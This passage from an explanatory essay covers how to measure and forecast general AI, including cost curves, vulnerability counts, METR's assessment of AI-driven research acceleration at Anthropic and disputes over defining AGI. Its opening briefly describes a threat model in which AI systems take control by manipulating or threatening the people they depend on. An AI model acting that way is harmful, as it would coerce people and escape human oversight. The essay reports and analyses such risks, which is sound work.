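It may also be hard to tell when AI has reached the milestone. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are replaceable. Suppose chip production has 1,000 essential steps, and for each one there is a 99.9% chance that AI could manage without people. If these chances are independent, the chance that it could manage all of them is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Running a factory for a month with nobody inside would not reveal a part that fails every ten years and that only one retired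 technician can repair.

Self-sufficiency could come too late to be a useful warning of danger. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control while they still need people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or threatening those people, and says developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

Self-sufficiency also doesn't require general intelligence. Bacteria have been copying themselves without human help for billions of years. An AI population that depended on chip factories would need very broad abilities, but one that ran on something as simple as bacteria might not. No current system comes close to self-sufficiency, so the milestone can't be used to rank current systems by capability.

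### Counting discoveries

Discoveries happen often enough for researchers to count them. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation, and looked for changes in the rate around January 2026. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, whether or not AI had made it.

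The clearest acceleration was in reports of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. People reported far more of them in less than eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data over the internet | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| The Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
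| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI clearly found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws had a label crediting AI. AI may have helped find other Microsoft flaws that weren't labeled, so the count doesn't measure how much of the rise AI caused.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists, but those lists are too short to show a reliable trend. Their count also ended a month before the Navier–Stokes proof. Papers provide more data than famous problems, and monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But a paper may contain no important discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that output per author had risen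 since late 2022, mostly because more people were writing papers together. The papers didn't seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before.

None of the seven series on optimisation showed a clear acceleration. In one of them, every new version of the chess engine Stockfish plays 20,000 games against the same old version on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and nothing unusual happened in 2026. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, given the many reports of AI improving algorithms. They suggest that AI companies may be keeping their best results secret.

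Counts like these record real results, and the Stockfish series measures progress without any human players. But a trivial flaw counts as much as a serious one, and 22 of cURL's 36 flaws had the lowest severity rating. Finding more flaws also doesn't necessarily mean larger effects. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery, so the gap may close.

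A count can also fall while AI remains just as capable. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its programmers add no new ones, and an AI finds 90% of the remaining flaws each year. It will find 900 in the first year, 90 in the second and 9 in the third.

The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on how hard people look. Cunningham and Rush think it may have risen so fast partly because people spent a lot of money looking. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

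### Capability as a cost curve

To separate ability from spending, one can fix the outcome and ask how likely a system is to achieve it with each budget. For an outcome $o$, the system's capability is then a function

$$P_o(m, c, t)$$

where $P_o$ is the probability of success with $m$ dollars, $c$ operations of computation and $t$ hours. Computation has its own place because money can't always buy it. A government cut off from advanced chips might have billions of dollars and still be unable to run the system, while a thief with stolen access to a data centre might pay nothing. Time is separate because some steps have to wait for others, so spending 60 times as much won't always turn 60 hours of work into one.

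If two of the three budgets are too large to limit the result, the function becomes a curve that depends only on the third. The curve can't slope downwards as long as the user can leave part of that budget unused.

Most familiar measures use only one point on the curve of performance against budget. In a survey of measures for METR (2026), Cunningham explains that a benchmark score is usually the height of the curve at one budget, while a price comparison fixes the height and compares the budgets needed to reach it. One point is enough if the curve soon flattens, but for many tasks it keeps rising, so the result depends partly on the budget the tester chooses. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because without the limit the models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate their time horizons.

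Anthropic described one of its own results largely by what the AI achieved and what it cost. HAWK is an experimental digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic, and it was designed to resist future quantum computers. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher, found an attack that cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of AI use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was not in use anywhere. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reported the weakness, although some of HAWK's designers work there.

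That outcome and its cost can be stated without comparing the model with a human cryptographer. However, a single success doesn't show how likely success was. Anthropic could have made the same announcement if a $100,000 attempt had only a 5% chance of working and happened to succeed. To draw the curve, Anthropic would have to make many attempts at several budgets and report the failures too.

The $100,000 also doesn't include staff time, which can be a large part of the cost. Anthropic spent about as much on AI for a second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Its researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check that result and write it up. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish.

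### Curves that cross

Suppose a factory wants to find the cause of a fault in its control software. System A quickly recognises common faults but can't find unusual ones. System B investigates every fault from the beginning, which is slow and expensive but works much more often. A simple model of such a curve is

$$P(x) = q\left(1 - e^{-x/b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the budget in dollars, $q$ is the system's chance of success with unlimited money, and $b$ determines how much money it needs to get close to that. If A has $q = 0.4$ and $b = 100$, and B has $q = 0.9$ and $b = 5{,}000$, their chances of success are:

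| Budget | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 2% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 16% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 78% |
| $100,000 | 40% | 90% |

The curves cross at about $2,900. Below that budget the factory should use A, and above it B. We can call one system more capable than another at finding faults only if its curve is at least as high at every budget and higher at some. Neither A nor B meets that condition, so we can't say which is more capable without stating a budget.

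Another study for METR (2026) looked for such a crossing between AI agents and people in AI research. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a given loss as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a person needs about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then gave several AI agents budgets of more than $10,000 and measured the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress.

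The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. With $3,000, a person would make training about 1.2% faster, cutting one second from the original 86. The best agents did better than people at smaller budgets and worse at larger ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent improvements disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, and newer models may do better.

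Even if an agent beats a person with $1,000, running it twice won't necessarily beat a person with $2,000. METR explains that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Similarly, someone who can reach only the lowest branches of an apple tree may pick them faster than anyone else, but a second hour won't help once those branches are bare.

Around 70% to 90% of the money spent on these runs paid for the experiments, and the rest paid for the agents themselves. A better set-up might therefore have cost much less. METR expects that the lower cost would hardly change the horizons, because the agents' curves had become nearly flat.

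An expenditure horizon compares an agent with people, so it no longer exists once the agent does better than people at every budget. The curves themselves can still be used to compare two AI systems after both have overtaken every human competitor.

### Falling prices

Any cost curve for AI soon goes out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for about 0.04 cents a question.

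The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. It fell fastest when the score was new, at 75-fold a year, and had slowed to less than fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an overall fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

If a system becomes $k$ times cheaper and nothing else about it changes, its new curve is

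$$P_{\text{new}}(x) = P_{\text{old}}(kx)$$

If the price of both systems had fallen 13-fold a year later, the factory's $1,000 would buy what $13,000 did before. System B would overtake A at about $230 instead of $2,900, so many users who had been right to choose A would now do better with B, even though neither system had changed.

However, a lower price doesn't raise the highest point of a curve. System A would still fail on 60% of faults if it were free. New models improve partly by raising that limit. METR quotes a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that new generations of models improve mainly by succeeding at more tasks and more reliably, and less by using fewer resources. Tracking the falling price of a fixed score misses this progress because it covers only scores that an earlier model had already reached.

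Roodman and Bye measured the 13-fold annual fall in price on benchmark questions with known answers, and nobody has shown that the price of original cryptography falls as fast. If it did, a $100,000 attack from Anthropic's results would cost about $7,700 a year later and less than $600 after two years. The cost of checking may not fall at all. If AI work costing $100,000 needs $30,000 of people's time to check, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total from $130,000 to about $37,700, less than fourfold.

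Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to technology. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying part of their customers' bills. If those subsidies ended, the cost curve would shift in dollars but not in computation.

### From one outcome to many

A cost curve describes a single outcome, so a measure of generality still needs a list of outcomes. With a weight $w_o$ for each one, and the weights adding up to 1, a system's average chance of success with budget $x$ is

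$$G(x) = \sum_o w_o P_o(x)$$

This resembles Legg and Hutter's equation with a budget added, and it has the same weakness, since the list and the weights determine which system ranks highest.

People have to draw up the list of outcomes, but it can include things people can't yet do, such as curing a disease nobody has cured. Such an outcome has no human time or score to use as a unit, but its success probability and cost would still mean the same as any other outcome's.

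Some of the most interesting outcomes can happen only once. Now that the attack on HAWK is public, a new model could look it up, so nobody can measure how likely that model would have been to discover it. The best substitute is a set of similar problems whose answers aren't public. Anthropic has worked with academics on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing models, which could at least provide enough problems to estimate a probability of success.

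Rare successes are also expensive to measure. If a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of achieving something with a budget of $100,000, testers would spend an average of about $100 million to see one success. A government worried about that outcome would want to know about the risk while it was still small, because the next model might succeed half the time. It could test smaller budgets or easier versions of the problem and extrapolate, but it would have to guess how the success rate changes with budget and difficulty. A success rate that seems to level off at a budget of $10,000 may rise again at $1 million.

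## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

Governments need forecasts to prepare for AI capabilities that don't exist yet, but the forecast dates can move by decades when the wording of the question changes.

The clearest example is an October 2023 survey by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues, who questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They randomly assigned some respondents to forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the median date was 2047 for every task, with a 10% chance by 2027, but 2116 for every occupation.

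The forecast dates for automating every task and for automating every occupation should be close together. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any job.

Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the 69-year gap, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had forecast when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and had thought of an occupation they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought of a priest or a midwife will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of writing code. The instructions for both questions were to consider what was feasible and ignore how fast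 people would adopt it. Some respondents may have allowed for slow adoption anyway, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works.

A year earlier, the median answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. The difference in wording therefore changed the medians more than a year of news did, even though that year included the release of ChatGPT. All these dates are now mainly of historical interest, because respondents gave them before developers had released models that reason step by step.

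### Rules for a forecasting site

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, has two well-known questions about general AI, with detailed rules. For the easier one, a single "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. In June 2026, the median forecast for this was 23 June 2028, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to March 2032.

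The rules may help explain why that forecast seems late for models that can solve famous open problems in mathematics. They allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. They also refer to a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer takes place. So the forecast depends on both how soon AI will have these abilities and how soon somebody will build and test a system that satisfies the rules.

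For the harder question, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car and score highly on two older benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of programming problems. In April 2026, the median forecast was August 2032 for this question and April 2028 for the easier one, according to Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of Metaculus pages. Robotics probably accounts for much of the difference. An older Longterm Wiki summary, from when OpenAI's o3 was among the closest systems to passing, gives a median of mid-2030 for the harder question, so the forecast moved about two years later while AI models improved a great deal.

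Metaculus also has questions that don't compare AI with people. One is whether the two leading AI companies will together have revenue of more than $1 trillion a year in 2030. In June the forecast was 70%, though only nine people had contributed.

### Four measures of the same period

Forecasters often extend past trends, so they need to know whether AI progress has sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a speed-up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

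For each measure, Epoch tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This is a good precaution because a flexible curve can fit the past almost perfectly and still predict badly.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, however, a single straight line for all models predicted best.

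Epoch suggests that WeirdML V2 differs because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for those conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. A forecaster can't assume that progress toward AI managing a hotel, for example, has sped up too.

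Changing the test's tasks can also change the forecast. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* now gives a growth rate of about tenfold a year. Horizons would take about 4.3 years to grow from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, at the old rate and about 2.2 years at the new one.

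Revenue doesn't depend on a choice of test questions, but combined revenue can grow faster each year even when no company's growth rate rises. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.75-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

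| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | $10 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion | $270 billion |
| Second company | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Total | $11 billion | $40 billion | $190 billion | $1,270 billion |
| Growth of total | | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold |

The total grows faster every year, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

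### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studied internal data such as the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

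The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. From October 2025, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use in research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

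METR says the real acceleration might be smaller because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The size of the speed-up depends on that earlier rate as much as on the recent one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a normal rate would have been 20, the speed-up would be 1.45 times. METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

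The result also depends on which models one includes. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. A one-time jump has different implications for 2027 than a lasting increase in speed. thezvi thinks a jump alone could still explain the results for public models, but not once METR's data on unreleased models are included.

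Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but without it readers can't tell whether a measure other than AECI would also show a factor of two.

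The exact factor matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has.

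Anthropic wrote in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by July. The uncertainty in these estimates is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

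Faster progress is also easy to confuse with faster researchers. Cotra argues that if capability improves twice as fast without faster growth in training computation, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to the square root of labour. AI would then have to multiply labour by four to nine, and Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. A company's AI could therefore be improving twice as fast while its researchers work ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

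### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

METR's factor of two compares how steeply AECI rose in two periods, so it depends on how the points on that scale are spaced. Suppose another scale $S$ ranks every model in the same order as an index $C$, so that $S = f(C)$ for some increasing function $f$. If the index was at $C_1$ in the earlier period and $C_2$ in the later one, the speed-up on the new scale is

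$$\frac{f'(C_2)}{f'(C_1)} \times \text{speed-up on the index}$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. If $f$ is a straight line, the two slopes are equal and the speed-up stays the same. If $f$ bends, the speed-up can become larger or smaller, or turn into a slowdown.

For example, suppose a company's best model gains 15 index points in one year and 29 in the next. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points double the time horizon at 80% reliability. On WeirdML, ten points multiply the ratio of points won to points lost by about 2.2. With invented starting values, the same three models look like this:

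| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 130 points | 145 points | 174 points | 1.9 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 446 hours | 63 |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 83% | 98% | 0.65 |

Depending on the measure, the company's progress has nearly doubled in speed, become 63 times as fast or slowed by a third. Counting doublings of the time horizon instead of hours again gives a speedup of 1.9 times, because the horizon doubles three times in the first year and 5.8 times in the second. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon in its test for this reason.

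METR also says that Anthropic made about two years of historical progress in one year. Although this estimate is given in years, it depends on the scale, because it compares the latest models with a straight-line continuation of the old trend on AECI. On a scale with different spacing, the same method would project the old trend to a different level of capability.

Other conclusions depend only on the order of the models, which is the same on all three scales in the table. For example, if one company reaches a certain level nine months after another, it is nine months behind on every scale that keeps that order.

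Forecasting when an AI system will first complete a named task doesn't require a capability scale. For example, whether AI finds a proof of a certain conjecture by 2028 doesn't depend on how the ECI is spaced. But a forecast that progress will be twice as fast in 2028 means little unless the forecaster specifies the scale and the period for comparison.

### Whether to keep the word AGI

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term "AGI". She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of related definitions. The term was good enough to indicate a general direction when AI was far from meeting any of them, but people have to be more specific as AI gets closer. Toner thinks that current systems already meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others'. One person may use "AGI" to mean o3 with tools, while another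 means an AI that could run civilisation without people.

Because AI is far better at some things than others, it could meet one definition of general AI years before another. Many people had expected a machine to meet all the definitions at about the same time, as a child gets better at most things while growing up. Toner suggests naming the milestone that would cause the change the speaker has in mind, such as fully automated AI research or a self-sufficient AI population. She accepts "superintelligence" as a way to say that AI still has a long way to go, because it is further away, though it is also vague. A reader replied that people were already stretching that word.

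Forecasters have partly taken this approach. After METR's report, several of them brought their dates forward, and thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they were forecasting different things. An AI that can fully automate AI research could arrive well before one that can do all digital work. Even "fully automated AI research" needs rules for what counts, because if a person still approves the budget once a month, some people will count the research as automated and others won't.

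Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, have a different objection. They consider intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, which both describes something and judges it to be good, so a definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. *Levels of AGI*, for instance, leaves out physical tasks, although these are no harder to measure. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" includes them, since a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept such judgements, but they object when companies present them as purely technical, and they want the public to help make them.

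In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and another group of co-authors went further and urged AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal" and to pursue more specific and more varied goals instead. This is a serious argument about what people should build, but it doesn't make forecasts unnecessary, because someone who thinks nobody should build a certain system may especially want to know how soon it could arrive.

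*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes keeping the term AGI but settling its definition before judging any claim that AGI has arrived. Each candidate definition would be scored on five criteria, then examined for who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. As a demonstration, the paper considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of AGI, human mental abilities or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions would have needed evidence that AI was replacing workers.

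One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so other assessors might reach different results. The procedure also needs someone with the authority to choose a definition. A regulator has that authority, and so do two companies signing a contract, but nobody can impose a definition on a public debate. A forecaster doesn't need it and only has to publish the definition with the forecast.

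### A forecast question without a human comparator

One way to avoid comparing AI with people is to ask about a result that a computer can check. For example:

> On 1 December 2028, an examiner will pick 100 programs at random from the 1,000 most-installed programs in the Debian version of Linux that are written in C and open files. Any developer may enter an AI system. For each program, the system must produce either a file of at most one megabyte that causes a memory error when the program opens it, or a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that no such file exists. The system gets 24 hours and $1,000 of computing per program, at that day's list prices, with no internet access or human help. For how many programs will the best system succeed? If nobody has run the test by 31 March 2029, the question is void.

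A memory error occurs when a program reads or changes memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often exploit it. The examiner doesn't have to know in advance whether a program has such a flaw, because a computer can check either answer. Nobody has to solve the problem first or estimate how long a person would take. The question would still work if AI had been far better than people at answering it for years.

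The forecast is a number rather than a pass or fail because a pass mark would make the result depend more on luck. A system that could handle 80% of all 1,000 programs would typically succeed on 76 to 84 of a random 100, so whether it reached a pass mark of 80 would be close to a coin toss. To see how much the forecast depends on money, a forecaster could ask the same question with budgets of $10 and $100,000.

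The last sentence of the question covers the possibility that nobody may organise the test. Without it, forecasters who expected AI to succeed but doubted that anyone would check would have to give a low probability, and readers couldn't tell whether they doubted AI's ability or only that the test would happen.

People still influence the question a lot. They wrote the programs and decided which ones to install, and somebody has to translate each program into a statement that Lean can check. A mistake in the translation could make a proof much too easy, so the examiner should publish the method months in advance so that others can look for errors.

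A score of 95 would be very important for computer security but little evidence of whether the same system could design a drug or run a railway. A forecaster interested in generality would need to ask similar questions about other results, preferably forecasting each separately.
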